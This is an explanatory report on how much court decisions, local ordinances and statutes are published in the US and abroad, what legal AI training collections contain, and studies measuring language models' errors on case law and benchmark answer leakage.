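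Ravel Law, a legal research company that LexisNexis later bought, financed Harvard's scanning in return for an eight-year restriction on commercial use (Duke Law, *Free Access to US Case Law*, 2024). This arrangement delayed the release for years. The restriction has now expired, so a company can build a legal AI tool on the Harvard collection without negotiating a licence like the one in the Alexi dispute.

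Harvard's data ends in 2018. A tool that relied on it alone could quote a 2015 decision accurately but have no record that a court overruled it in 2021. CourtListener collects new decisions from court websites as they appear, but these versions may differ from the final printed text. In April 2026 the Free Law Project announced that it was scanning the books published since Harvard stopped. *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law* (Price, 2026) reported that the project had scanned over 200,000 pages, about 8% of the 2.5 million it aimed to reach by the fall.

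The scanned pages also contain the publishers' editorial material, which is risky to copy after the Ross ruling. The Free Law Project wrote software called Blackletter that removes this material from each page, leaving the judge's words. People used to do this by hand, which made large scanning projects slow.

The Free Law Project says CourtListener has more than 99% of the precedential decisions ever published in the United States. This is compatible with McAlister's results, because federal appeals courts publish only about 12% of their merits decisions as precedent. CourtListener also holds many non-precedential decisions, but the 99% figure does not measure how many of those it lacks. Scanning more books won't help much with decisions like *Jones v. Gelb*, which never appeared in one.

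### Eviction, debt and traffic cases

PACER covers only the federal courts, but state and local courts hear the great majority of American cases. They handle most of the disputes ordinary people get into, such as evictions, unpaid debts, traffic tickets, divorces and small claims. No national system collects their files, and each state, and sometimes each county, decides what to put online.

Better access would not solve the whole problem, because most of these cases produce hardly any legal reasoning to collect. When a landlord sues to evict a tenant for unpaid rent and the tenant doesn't come to court, the judge usually signs a default judgment, a standard form that gives the landlord the apartment. If the tenant does come, the hearing may last a few minutes and end with a spoken ruling. Lawsuits over debts such as credit card bills also often end in default judgments, because the borrower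 never responds. Most drivers pay their traffic tickets without contesting them, and some local courts don't record the hearings of those who do.

An appeal could produce a written opinion, but few people appeal eviction or traffic cases. A tenant may have to pay a filing fee and keep up with the rent while the appeal is pending, and many have moved out by then. A driver would spend more on a lawyer than on the fine. The few appeals tend to involve unusual facts, a large sum, or an organisation that wants to change the law, so a model that learns eviction law from published opinions learns from an unrepresentative set of evictions.

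State statutes also set many of the basic rules for eviction and debt cases, such as how much notice a landlord must give and how long a creditor has to sue. Most of these statutes are easy to find online, so a model may answer questions about them well without having seen any local judgments. It has less information about what local lawyers learn in court, such as how judges in a particular county treat a partial rent payment or whether a photograph of a leaking ceiling is likely to be enough evidence.

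Courts may also have good reason not to publish every eviction file. Landlords use these records to screen applicants, so a tenant who won an eviction case may still be rejected for the next apartment because of it. California keeps many eviction records out of public view for this reason. Courts could instead publish the judge's reasoning with the names removed, but in most eviction cases the judge doesn't write any reasoning down.

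### City and county ordinances

Some everyday questions depend on local ordinances instead of court decisions. A city may limit rent increases, require a permit for a food cart or ban overnight parking. These laws are public, but until recently nobody had assembled them into a national collection that software could read. Private companies host most local codes on websites designed for reading one page at a time, and no central list shows which company hosts which town's code.

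*Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, June 2026) describes a collection of legal codes from 9,239 cities and counties. The team wrote software that downloaded codes through a web browser, with different instructions for each major hosting company, and collected others by hand from towns that host their own. Some sites made the team wait fifteen seconds between requests or tried to block automated visitors. Several towns had the same name, so their files overwrote one another.

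The result was about seven million pages, some of them scans, in thousands of layouts. A small AI model turned the page images into text, and other software divided the text into individual laws. The processing cost about 30 cents per thousand pages, or roughly $2,100 in total. At that price, the main obstacle to a national collection was downloading the codes.

Peskoff and colleagues describe the full collection as nearly all of the city and county codes that are publicly available. But the United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so the collection covers roughly a quarter of them. Many of the places it leaves out are small and may have few ordinances or keep them in a binder at the town hall.

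The public version is much smaller. It has one code for each of 2,309 of the 3,144 counties, either the county's own or its largest city's, whichever is longer. The team held back about 7,000 other codes, which they plan to share with researchers who sign an agreement, because if AI companies trained on everything, nobody could use the collection to test whether a model had learned local law or just memorised the test.

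Peskoff and colleagues say that the counties in the public version represent 94% of the US population, but far fewer people live under the codes it contains. Cook County, Illinois, for example, can contribute either its own code or Chicago's, but the suburb of Evanston has its own landlord and tenant ordinance. A tool that searched the public version for an Evanston tenant might find the county's ordinance instead, which does not apply there.

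Using one code per county also works better in some regions than in others. In much of the country, counties regulate land and development, while cities deal more with noise and public order. In the Northeast, towns control most land use, so a county code there may contain little about zoning. A state law may also override a local one, and LOCUS does not record when this happens. The researchers acknowledge these limits and present the collection as material for search tools, which would still have to determine which law applies.

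Its topic labels may also be unreliable. A cheap AI model sorted a sample of the laws into categories such as zoning and business licensing, and the team used its answers to train the software that labelled the rest. When the team gave about 109,000 of the hardest classifications to a stronger model, it agreed with only 60% of them. The easier classifications were presumably more reliable, but a search that depends on the labels could miss a relevant ordinance.

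Peskoff and colleagues did not test whether access to LOCUS makes a model's answers about local law more accurate, and the usual tests would not measure this either. LegalBench, a widely used set of 162 legal tasks for language models, includes no tasks on local ordinances, so a model could do very well on it without knowing any city's parking rules.

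## What national court registries publish, and what legal training collections contain

Outside North America, governments run many of the large court databases, and their publication rules differ so much that a single country can dominate an international collection. In August 2026, the SecondLayer Legal Corpus held 165 million full-text decisions from 20 jurisdictions, including 134 million (81%) from Ukraine. Volodymyr Ovcharov describes the corpus in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, which uses part of it to test language models in five languages.

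### Three decisions for every Ukrainian

The table compares Ovcharov's counts for six countries with their approximate populations. Ukraine's population is an estimate from just before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

| Country | Decisions in the corpus | Population | Decisions per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 133.6 million | 41 million | 3,300 |
| Poland | 2.83 million | 37 million | 76 |
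| Netherlands | 920,000 | 18 million | 51 |
| Czech Republic | 870,000 | 11 million | 80 |
| France | 720,000 | 69 million | 10 |
| Lithuania | 51,000 | 2.9 million | 18 |

The corpus has about 300 times as many decisions per person from Ukraine as from France, even though France has the most people of the six countries and lawyers in many countries study the rulings of its highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation. The main reason is probably that Ukrainian law requires courts to post every decision, whereas France is still releasing its courts' decisions in stages.

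The counts show what one project collected, so they are only a rough guide to policy. Lithuanian courts decide far more than 51,000 cases a year, so Lithuania's low total probably reflects the project's collecting more than the courts themselves. The French decisions come from a database that leaves out the administrative courts, which have their own open data site, according to the European e-Justice Portal. Ukraine's total includes search warrants and other interim rulings, so one criminal case can add several documents.

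The size of the Ukrainian registry is uncertain. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026) counted 101.4 million records in May 2026, about 32 million fewer than Ovcharov counted by August. The registry grows by a little over eight million decisions a year, so new cases cannot explain the gap. One count may include duplicates or documents that the other left out. Even the lower count is 36 times Poland's.

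### Ukraine's registry and the war

Ukraine opened its registry in 2006. Courts at every level must post their civil, criminal, commercial and administrative decisions within five days. Before posting, they replace personal details with codes such as OSOBA_1 ("person 1"), and the text isn't copyrighted, according to *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026), Ovcharov's earlier set of tests on Ukrainian decisions. A developer there doesn't face the ban on bulk downloading that led to CanLII's lawsuit in Canada.

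Processing this much text is no longer difficult either. The citation study took about five hours on one server to search 100.7 million decisions for references to other legal texts.

But 100 million decisions contain fewer than 100 million legal rules, because Ukrainian judges mostly cite legislation instead of earlier cases, and a large share of any country's decisions are routine. A model could learn from these decisions how judges usually apply an article of the civil code, everyday practice that American eviction courts rarely write down. It would presumably learn very little from the thousandth order of the same type.

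The war has given Ukraine a strong reason to publish less. Denys Maslov, who chairs the parliamentary committee on legal policy, told its members that Russia was still using court registry data to direct its fire, according to Sud.ua's *Court rulings may be closed in the registry for a year* (2026). A judgment about a contract dispute could, for instance, reveal the address of a weapons factory.

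Bill 7033-d would bar courts from publishing the names of military units or the addresses of defence plants in their decisions. It would also delay the release of rulings on searches, seizures and covert surveillance by a year. The public would not see the judge's reasoning in draft evasion cases until a year after martial law ends. Judges could also withhold other details they considered dangerous.

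The defence ministry and the security service broadly supported the bill. Critics at the committee's meeting on June 3, 2026 objected that a search is no longer secret once the police have carried it out. Someone who was away during the search might have to wait a year to find out why it happened or to challenge it. The critics also suspected that investigators wanted to hide their own mistakes. The committee put the bill on hold.

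Removing a factory's address from a ruling is much easier to justify than withholding the whole ruling, because a legal AI tool needs the reasoning but not the address. If the draft evasion rule became law, a model trained on the registry would have almost no recent examples of how judges handle a charge that many Ukrainian men now worry about.

### France releases its decisions from the top down

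French law also provides for the release of all public judgments, but courts have taken years to put this into practice. The Cour de cassation must by law publish the decisions of the ordinary civil and criminal courts online for free, according to the terms of use for Judilibre, the database it built for this purpose. It must first replace the names of the people involved.

The justice ministry set a timetable in an order, the *Arrêté du 28 avril 2021*. The Cour de cassation released its own decisions first, and the civil decisions of the appeal courts followed in 2022. Some first-instance civil courts joined at the end of 2023. As of April 2025, labour courts were among the remaining stages, and the release of criminal decisions from trial and appeal courts was due to begin in 2026, according to *Numérisation et anonymisation des arrêts* (2025), a presentation published by AHJUCAF, an association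 of French-speaking supreme courts.

The main first-instance courts, the tribunaux judiciaires, completed 1.4 million civil cases in 2025, not counting separations and election disputes, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Justice civile et commerciale* (2026). The SecondLayer corpus contains about half that many French decisions, counting every year and every level of court.

Publishing the highest courts' rulings first makes sense if the aim is to state the law, since those rulings carry the most weight, but it is less helpful for someone with an ordinary dispute. The Cour de cassation reviews whether the lower court applied the law correctly and does not retry the facts. A model trained mainly on its rulings would have seen many arguments about what a rule means but few about whether a tenant's photographs proved that the flat was damp.

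In May 2025 the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a French judges' union, objected to the release of judges' names. It cited threats and attacks on the courts and described the publication of names as an "insidious" pressure on judges' work. It also warned that people could use a complete set of decisions to build statistical models. French law already makes it a crime to reuse judges' identities to analyse or predict how they decide, but that ban does not address the use of published names to threaten judges.

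A French presentation published by the Council of Europe (2025) in November listed the treatment of judges' and companies' names as still under discussion. Removing judges' names would hardly affect legal advice, because a rule does not depend on who applied it. Company names matter more because a reader may need them to follow a trademark dispute or connect two rulings about the same merger.

Removing details from a court decision makes it safer to publish but sometimes harder to understand. A report published on Vie publique, the French government's public information site, proposes letting selected users receive fuller versions of decisions under agreements with the Cour de cassation, possibly for a fee. The court could then set conditions on how those users handle personal data. The arrangement could also give a large publisher better data than a start-up that can only afford the free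 version.

### Selection in Germany

According to guidelines from the Council of Europe, limits on storage and publication led courts to build databases that held only some supreme court rulings, or just their summaries. Storage is now cheap, but many courts still publish only some of their decisions.

Germany's Federal Administrative Court held in 1997 that courts must publish decisions worth publishing, which leaves each court to decide which ones qualify. The federal courts put most of their reasoned decisions online, but the state courts, which hear nearly all ordinary cases, publish very few. Hanjo Hamann, a legal scholar, estimated in 2021 that German courts publish less than 1% of their decisions.

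Privacy and cost both keep the publication rate low. Court staff have traditionally removed names by hand, and they must also look for details that would identify someone indirectly, such as a rare job in a small town. This takes time, so courts have little reason to do it for a decision that nobody has asked to see.

German courts mostly publish decisions that a judge found legally interesting, so the published decisions overrepresent hard questions, much as American appeals overrepresent unusual evictions. Models may still handle German law well, because the federal statutes are free online, courts start from the codes, and lawyers have written about those codes in great detail. A model may therefore state correctly what the civil code requires of a landlord but have little information about how the court in Kassel usually applies it.

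Even published decisions may lack the information that makes them useful as data. Ovcharov wanted to include Germany in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, but the field for each decision's subject was empty. *Multi-Legal-Bench* also omits the United States and United Kingdom because their decisions did not come with the labels that the tests needed.

### China's shrinking archive

China moved from openness towards restriction. The Supreme People's Court launched China Judgments Online in 2013 and told courts across the country to post most of their judgments. By 2020 the site had more than 100 million documents. The number posted each year then fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 5.1 million in 2023, according to figures from the Supreme People's Court. Legal scholars who follow the site also documented that published judgments had disappeared, including many from lawsuits against the government.

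The court has defended the change by pointing to the harm publication can cause. An old judgment can make it harder for a person to find work or for a company to borrow money. These harms are real, and other countries restrict access for the same reasons. But they poorly explain the removal of lawsuits against officials, and redaction could have prevented some of the harm. In 2024 the court opened a separate public library of model cases, which started with fewer than 4,000, all chosen by the courts.

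Developers who downloaded judgments before the slowdown still have them. One widely used set, CAIL, dates from 2018 and contains 2.6 million criminal cases, according to *BLAD* (Sakhawat, 2026), a study of Bangladeshi law discussed below. A company that starts collecting now cannot easily build an equally broad set of recent judgments.

Many of the judgments in the older copies apply statutes that have since been repealed. In January 2021, a new Civil Code replaced China's separate statutes on contracts, marriage, property and several other subjects. The courts posted the most judgments just before that date and far fewer afterwards. A training set of everything available would therefore contain many more cases decided under the repealed statutes than under the current code. Much of the old law survived in the new code, but the article numbers changed, so a model could easily cite an article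 that is no longer in force.

### Paying to read South Korean judgments

Anonymising judgments does not guarantee open access. South Korean courts anonymise theirs but charge 1,000 won (less than a dollar) to open most of them online. As with PACER, the fee matters mainly to someone who wants a whole collection. A million judgments would cost a billion won, or roughly $700,000.

The restrictions limited what Lee, On and colleagues (2025) could check in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. The researchers took 24,406 district court judgments from LBOX, a private legal database whose operator employs one of them. Each model received the facts of a case and the plaintiff's demand, then had to predict the court's order and explain its reasoning. The researchers graded the outcome and the reasoning, but did not check whether the models cited real cases. They considered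 this infeasible because Korean judgments "are not freely disclosed to the public".

Checking a model's citations would have been hard even with full access. The team found at least 25 Supreme Court cases that courts had cited for the same rule about fraudulent transfers of property. A typical judgment cited only one or two of them, so a model could cite a correct case that did not appear in the judgment used for grading.

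The study also offers some direct evidence that supplying law improves answers. The researchers gave a small model, Gemma 3 4B, ten statutes or leading cases that a search program had selected for each problem. Its score rose by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and it improved at both spotting and resolving legal issues. Commercial models showed similar results. The gain is small and leaves most of the errors in place. GPT-4.1, the best of the 12 models in the main comparison, scored only 5.71 without the added material.

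Language was a separate obstacle. Lee and colleagues left out Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek because the models could not answer these problems in fluent Korean. More Korean text of any kind might have helped, but publishing every Korean judgment would not by itself have made them fluent.

### Bangladesh has statutes online but few usable judgments

Researchers have only recently assembled Bangladesh's statutes in a form that software can use. The government's website shows the laws one page at a time, and the formatting varies with the age of the law. Sakhawat wrote a program that copied the site and split each act into sections and footnotes. The resulting dataset, BLAD, has 1,484 acts passed between 1799 and 2025. The largest earlier collection had 595 acts and was only in English.

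Bangladeshi law is written in English and Bengali. The Penal Code of 1860 is in English, newer acts are generally in Bengali, and some documents mix the two. Someone who asks in Bengali about a theft charge may need an answer based on the Penal Code, but a search tool that looks only for Bengali words would miss it.

BLAD marks 203 of its acts as repealed, so a developer can keep a tool from presenting them as current law. It also includes the amendments recorded in the website's footnotes. But nobody has checked the whole collection by hand, and Sakhawat did not test whether using the dataset makes a model's answers more accurate.

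The dataset also contains no court decisions. How serious this gap is depends on the kind of legal system Bangladesh has, which Sakhawat calls "civil-law" in one place and "hybrid" in another. The country inherited much of its law from British rule, and its constitution makes the Supreme Court's rulings binding on the lower courts. A phone assistant built on BLAD alone could therefore quote the Penal Code correctly but miss a Supreme Court ruling that changed how judges read it.

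BLAD is also tiny by the standards of AI training. Its acts contain about 2.5 million words and punctuation marks, which would fit in a few long prompts to a current model. The problem with Bangladesh's statutes was that nobody had organized the text, whereas its judgments still need to be collected.

### What the open training collections hold

A country can publish millions of court decisions that no model is trained on. The best public evidence of what models are trained on comes from open training collections, which list their sources.

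At the end of 2020, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI released the Pile, an early and influential collection of AI training text. About 51 of its 825 gigabytes were American court opinions from CourtListener, in a part called FreeLaw. It had no comparable set of judgments from any other country. Training on the Pile would thus expose a model to a great deal of American case law, but to information about other countries' courts mainly through mentions in general web pages, books and articles.

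*Pile of Law*, from 2022, is larger and more varied. Hou and colleagues give its size as 291.5 gigabytes and list contracts, administrative rules and legislative records alongside court opinions. Most of the material is American, with some from Canada and Europe.

*MultiLegalPile* was an attempt to correct the imbalance, with 689 gigabytes in 24 languages. About 292 of those gigabytes are *Pile of Law* itself, 179 come from European Union law, and 106 are web pages that a filter identified as legal. Only 112 gigabytes, or 16% of the total, come from sources that its makers gathered country by country.

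The European Union part makes coverage look more even than it is. The EU publishes its laws in all its official languages, so the Lithuanian and French texts largely state the same rules. A model can learn legal Lithuanian from them, but not how much notice a landlord in Vilnius has to give, because Lithuanian law sets that.

Not all newer collections are more international. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text from 2025, again takes its court decisions from American sources, Harvard's scanned cases and CourtListener's opinions. These were the obvious choice for a team that wanted clear permission to use everything. Specialist legal collections also cover few languages. Of the nine that Hou and colleagues list for training legal models, four are in Chinese, four in English and one in Korean.

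The decisions from Ukraine's registry in the citation study take up 1.1 terabytes, more than all of *MultiLegalPile*. The two are closer to equal in number of letters, because computers usually need twice as much space to store a Cyrillic letter as a Latin one.

A developer who collects text by crawling the web may get few court decisions, because a crawler follows links and court databases often show a decision only after someone searches for it. Ukrainian makes up just 0.5% of mC4, a large multilingual collection of web pages, and Russian makes up eighteen times as much, according to Ovcharov. Ukraine could therefore be poorly represented in a model's training data even though it publishes the most court decisions.

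The leading commercial models may have been trained on far more than the open collections, but their developers do not disclose the data. Ovcharov looked for indirect signs of what models had been trained on by comparing nine models' accuracy on decisions from 2023 or earlier with their accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards. A model that had memorised the older decisions should do worse on decisions too recent to be in its training data.

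All nine models did slightly worse on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The pattern does not look like memorisation, because the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 lost 3.0 points while Llama 3.3, whose training data ended in December 2023, lost 2.4. These results are weak evidence about what the models had read, however, because the tests supplied the text of each decision and the models had little need to remember it.

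### When a test contains its own answers

Court registries are used to build tests as well as to train models. Courts have already labelled each decision with facts such as the type of court or the form of the ruling, so a researcher can produce thousands of questions with answers with little effort. For example, the researcher might give a model a French decision and ask whether it came from a first-instance court, an appeal court or the Cour de cassation.

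A decision of the Cour de cassation opens with the words "Cour de cassation", so the text itself can reveal the answer. To measure how often this happened, Ovcharov wrote a simple keyword search that used no AI. It looked for the possible answers in the first 1,500 characters of a decision and returned the longest one it found, or the most common answer if it found none.

The program scored 84% on the French question, where always guessing the same answer would have scored 33%. It scored 96% on a Dutch question about whether a document was a ruling or an advisory opinion, where guessing would have scored 50%. It scored 66% on a similar Polish question, and the best of the nine AI models scored only about seven points higher.

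Ovcharov then hid the giveaway words and tested the models again. On the Dutch question, Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than chance. Across six such tests, eight of the nine models lost significant accuracy in at least four. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5, never lost more than 4.2 points, so a stronger model could work out the answer from the rest of the document. When the words were visible, Qwen3 32B had appeared to be as good as Claude Sonnet 5 at the Dutch question.

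The models did much worse when the text they were given did not contain the answer. One test gave them the facts of a French case and asked for the outcome. Most of these cases came from the Cour de cassation, where it is hard to tell from the facts alone whether the lower court made a legal error. Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 44%, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common outcome.

Errors in a test can also make models look worse than they are. An earlier version of *Multi-Legal-Bench* marked answers wrong if they included Czech accents, so a model that wrote "usnesení" (a procedural ruling) got no credit because the answer key had "usneseni". Accuracy on the Czech question appeared to range from 0.3% to 74.8%. After Ovcharov fixed the scoring, the same models scored between 69.8% and 93.1%. Readers who expected models to struggle with a small country's law could easily have taken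 the earlier scores as proof.

The corrected results do not show that models do better where more decisions are available. On questions about the type of court, the seven models in the original comparison scored 73% to 99% for Lithuania and 52% to 60% for Poland, although the corpus has about 55 times as many Polish decisions. These scores are hard to compare directly because the Polish question offered six answers and the Lithuanian one four, and the two countries organise their courts differently. Recognising a type of court is also very different from knowing the law it applies.

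## An experiment on American case law: errors by court, region and age of the case

In 2024 Dahl and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how often chatbots misstate American case law. They asked four models more than 800,000 questions about individual federal cases. On questions with a known answer, the models were wrong between 58% and 88% of the time. Those models are now obsolete, but the study also compared errors across courts, regions and periods, so it can help test whether models do worse on cases that fewer people write about.

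### Fifteen thousand cases and fourteen questions

The researchers drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts. They spread each sample evenly across years, and the lower-court samples also across circuits or states. The 1850s therefore counted as much as the 1950s in the Supreme Court sample, although lawyers today ask about cases from the 1950s far more often. As a result, the overall error rates are a poor guide to how often a lawyer would have encountered errors in practice.

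All the cases came from the printed volumes of federal decisions, so the sample left out all state court decisions. It also left out unpublished decisions, the kind most often missing from databases.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They answered from memory, without searching for anything. The fourteen questions fell into three groups:

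- Four easy ones asked whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion.
- Four harder ones asked whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, and asked for a quotation, the name of a case that the opinion cites, and the year in which a later decision overruled it.
- Six demanding ones asked whether two cases agree, and asked for a case's facts, how it reached the court, what happened to it afterwards, its core legal question and its central holding.

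For most questions the researchers tried two prompts, one with only the question and one that began with three solved examples, such as *Brown v. Board of Education* followed by its citation, "347 U.S. 483". The main error rates come from the prompts with examples.

### Scoring answers with and without an answer key

For nine of the questions, the researchers could look up the right answer in existing databases. The error rate was the share of answers that did not match the databases. If a model declined to answer, the researchers did not count that as an error.

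No database lists the right answer to "What was the central holding?" in a form that software can compare. For this and four similar questions, the researchers asked each model the same thing twice, at a setting that lets its answers vary. GPT-4 then judged whether the two answers contradicted each other. With N cases, the estimate was

π ≥ (1/N) Σ 1[answer₁ contradicts answer₂],

where π is the true error rate and the bracket counts 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. Two contradictory answers cannot both be true, so every contradiction reveals at least one error. A model that repeats the same mistake escapes notice, which is why the result is a lower bound.

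One example is *Gunther v. Liverpool and London and Globe Insurance Company*. A model first answered that an insurer's liability for a lost ship is limited to the ship's actual value. When asked again, it answered that a foreign insurance company can sue in federal court only if it does business in the state. GPT-4 classified the answers as contradictory, so the case counted as an error.

Both answers were wrong. The case concerned fire insurance on a two-story hotel, not a ship. According to the summary printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Gunther v. Liverpool & London & Globe Ins. Co.* (1890), the policy became void if anyone acting for the hotel's tenant drew kerosene near a lighted lamp. If the model had described the ship in both answers, the method would have recorded no error.

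The formula gives a lower bound on how often a model errs at least once in two attempts. A model that gave one right and one wrong answer about every case would contradict itself every time, yet only half its answers would be wrong. A user who asks once could therefore, in theory, see fewer errors than the lower bound suggests.

The method missed many errors. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the stated holdings on Westlaw, one for each case, choosing answers that had passed the contradiction test where they could. Of the 300 answers, 115 had passed the test but only 42 were correct, so at least 73 had passed and were still wrong.

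Using GPT-4 as a judge seems to have been a smaller problem. Two of the researchers judged 100 pairs themselves, and they agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other.

### What the overall rates leave out

GPT-4 got the fewest answers wrong (58%), followed by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 (88%). Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the researchers' own summary, reports a range of 69% to 88% from an earlier version of the study that did not include GPT-4.

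These rates depend heavily on how the researchers asked. When they requested a quotation from an appeals court decision without showing examples, GPT-4 declined 99.9% of the time and so made almost no errors. When they showed it three examples first, it declined only 36% of the time, and its error rate rose to 64%. The examples encouraged it to produce something that looked like a quotation.

Llama 2's poor result has a similar cause. When its prompts included examples, it labeled all 15,000 real cases as nonexistent. Without examples, it labeled 16% to 30% of them as nonexistent, depending on the court.

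The quotation scores also look suspicious because GPT-4, when given examples, answered wrongly or refused to answer for practically all 5,000 Supreme Court cases. It should have been able to quote at least some famous opinions, so the software that matched quotations to opinions may have been too strict.

Still, the models did badly on questions that can be scored with little doubt. When given examples, GPT-4 was wrong about whether the court affirmed or reversed in 45% of Supreme Court cases and 50% of appeals court cases, and random guessing would be wrong half the time. It was also wrong 45% of the time about whether two Supreme Court cases agreed with each other.

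### Supreme Court cases against the rest

Dahl and colleagues report that errors increased at each step down from the Supreme Court to the courts of appeals and then the district courts. GPT-4's results on individual questions follow this pattern less consistently. The table shows its error rates when the prompts included examples. The last two rows instead show how often it contradicted itself on 100 cases from each level of court when the prompts had no examples.

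| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is a quotation from it? | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| What case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What were the facts? | 46% | 75% | 71% |
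| What was the central holding? | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The steepest increase is partly a result of how the question was designed. The researchers gave the models each case's citation, which reveals the level of the court. That left one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals court case and 94 for a district court case. A model with no information about the cases beyond their citations would show the same pattern.

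On the other five questions with an answer key, GPT-4's average error rate falls from 67% for the Supreme Court to 63% for the appeals courts and 58% for the district courts. This drop is misleading too, because GPT-4 declined to answer more often when asked about lower courts. It refused to give a citation for 73% of the district court cases and was wrong about nearly all the others. It gave the right citation for 14% of Supreme Court cases but only about 0.1% of district court cases.

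Counting correct answers avoids the problem. On the same five questions, GPT-4 was right 26% of the time on Supreme Court cases, 19% on appeals court cases and 22% on district court cases. The other models also did better on Supreme Court cases and about equally badly on the two lower levels. GPT-3.5's error rates, for example, were 68%, 78% and 77%.

The results therefore point to a gap between the Supreme Court and all the courts below it. They give little reason to think that the models knew less about published district court decisions than about published appeals court ones. The self-contradictions are consistent with this, since the differences between the two lower levels are small enough to be due to chance.

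### Regions, famous cases and old cases

Among the appeals courts, the models did best on cases from the Ninth Circuit (which includes California), the Second (which includes New York), the First and the Third, all on the coasts. They tended to do worse on cases from circuits in the middle of the country. Dahl and colleagues connect this pattern to the influence of the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits. The D.C. Circuit is an exception, because the models did worst on its cases even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court.

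The number of decisions in databases does not explain this ranking either. McAlister found that Westlaw's coverage was nearly complete for the D.C. Circuit and had large gaps for the First Circuit, yet the models did better on the First. The decisions she found missing were unpublished and so outside this sample, but the comparison still shows that models do not necessarily perform well on a court with good database coverage.

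Some of the regional differences may come from guessing. The models named the best-known courts and judges too often. If a model answers "Ninth Circuit" whenever it is unsure, it will be right about many Ninth Circuit cases even without information about them. The same tendency could help explain why the models did well on district court cases from New York, though not why they also did well on cases from Hawaii and Idaho.

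The researchers scored each case's prominence by how often other cases cited it, giving more weight to citations from cases that were themselves often cited. Among Supreme Court cases, the models made fewer errors on the more prominent ones. For every model except Llama 2, errors dropped sharply among the most prominent tenth of cases. This is better evidence for the importance of training data than the comparison between courts, because all these cases came from one court and each question had much the same possible answers from case to case.

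The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court decisions from the decades after the Second World War, especially those from 1953 to 1969, and the most on the oldest and newest decisions. The sample ended in 2015, years before the models were trained, so the models could have seen even the newest cases, but later courts and commentators had had less time to discuss them.

### False premises and misplaced confidence

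People without legal training may ask questions that rest on a false premise. To simulate this, Dahl and colleagues asked models what a named judge had argued in dissent in cases where that judge had not dissented. GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. GPT-3.5 accepted it in 34% and 41%, and PaLM 2 almost always accepted it.

The models were also asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled certain decisions, none of which it had ever overruled. GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% of the time and PaLM 2 every time. The prompt called for only the year, which left little room to point out the false premise, so a more natural question might have produced fewer errors.

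Llama 2 rarely accepted either premise, but often because it wrongly said that the real case or judge did not exist. The researchers counted these answers as successful rejections.

The researchers tested whether the models could tell real cases from invented ones by making up cases such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong" and asking if they were real. GPT-3.5 said yes to 66% of the invented Supreme Court cases and 97% of the invented district court cases, so its near-perfect score on real cases is very weak evidence that it could recognize them.

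GPT-4 accepted at most 7% of the invented cases as real. Dahl and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to deny that any case exists, but that seems too harsh, since GPT-4 recognised roughly 80% of the real cases when asked the same way. But the invented names may have been easy to spot. For example, "SolarFlare Technologies" sounds too modern for a party to a nineteenth-century lawsuit.

The researchers then tested whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They asked each question ten more times and measured confidence as the share of answers that agreed with the model's main answer. If a model gives the same answer eight times in ten, but such answers are right only 60% of the time, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

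All four models were overconfident. On average, confidence and accuracy differed by 6 points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. When GPT-4 named the author of a Supreme Court opinion, the gap was 45 points. GPT-4 was the most accurate model overall, but it repeated its mistakes more consistently than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, so asking it again would have been a poor way to check its answers.

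A statistical adjustment reduced GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 3 points. The same adjustment narrowed Llama 2's gap only by lowering its confidence in nearly every answer to below 30%, so a user who relied on those scores would distrust nearly all its answers.

### Did scarce data cause the errors?

Dahl and colleagues did not have the training data, so they could not count how often each case appeared in it. Stanford HAI's summary says only that the differences "could be due to" some cases being cited and discussed more often. Prominence, which measures citations by courts, is a reasonable substitute for that count because a case that many courts cite will appear in many documents. But a model also learns from news reports, textbooks and websites, and a case about a celebrity could have few citations but extensive press coverage.

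If the explanation is right, these cases probably appeared too few times in the models' training data. Every sampled opinion had appeared in print, and the researchers took their cases from Harvard's digitised collection, so the models may well have seen most of the opinions once or twice. Kandpal and colleagues' results on trivia suggest that this is often too little for a model to recall a fact. Publishing more court decisions would do little to help models recall a case whose text is already available but that nobody discusses.

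Obscure cases also differ from famous ones in ways unrelated to training. The question about citations gave the model only the name of the case, and lower courts decide many cases with names like "United States v. Smith". Even a person with a complete law library might not know which one the researchers meant. A famous case is also more likely to have a clear holding, because later courts have spent years restating it.

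A more recent experiment shows that old cases can be hard for a model even when it has the text. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 pairs in which a Supreme Court decision explicitly overruled an earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later decision and asked which case it had overruled. GPT-5 identified the overruled case in 82% of the pairs from 1954 onwards, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of the earlier ones.

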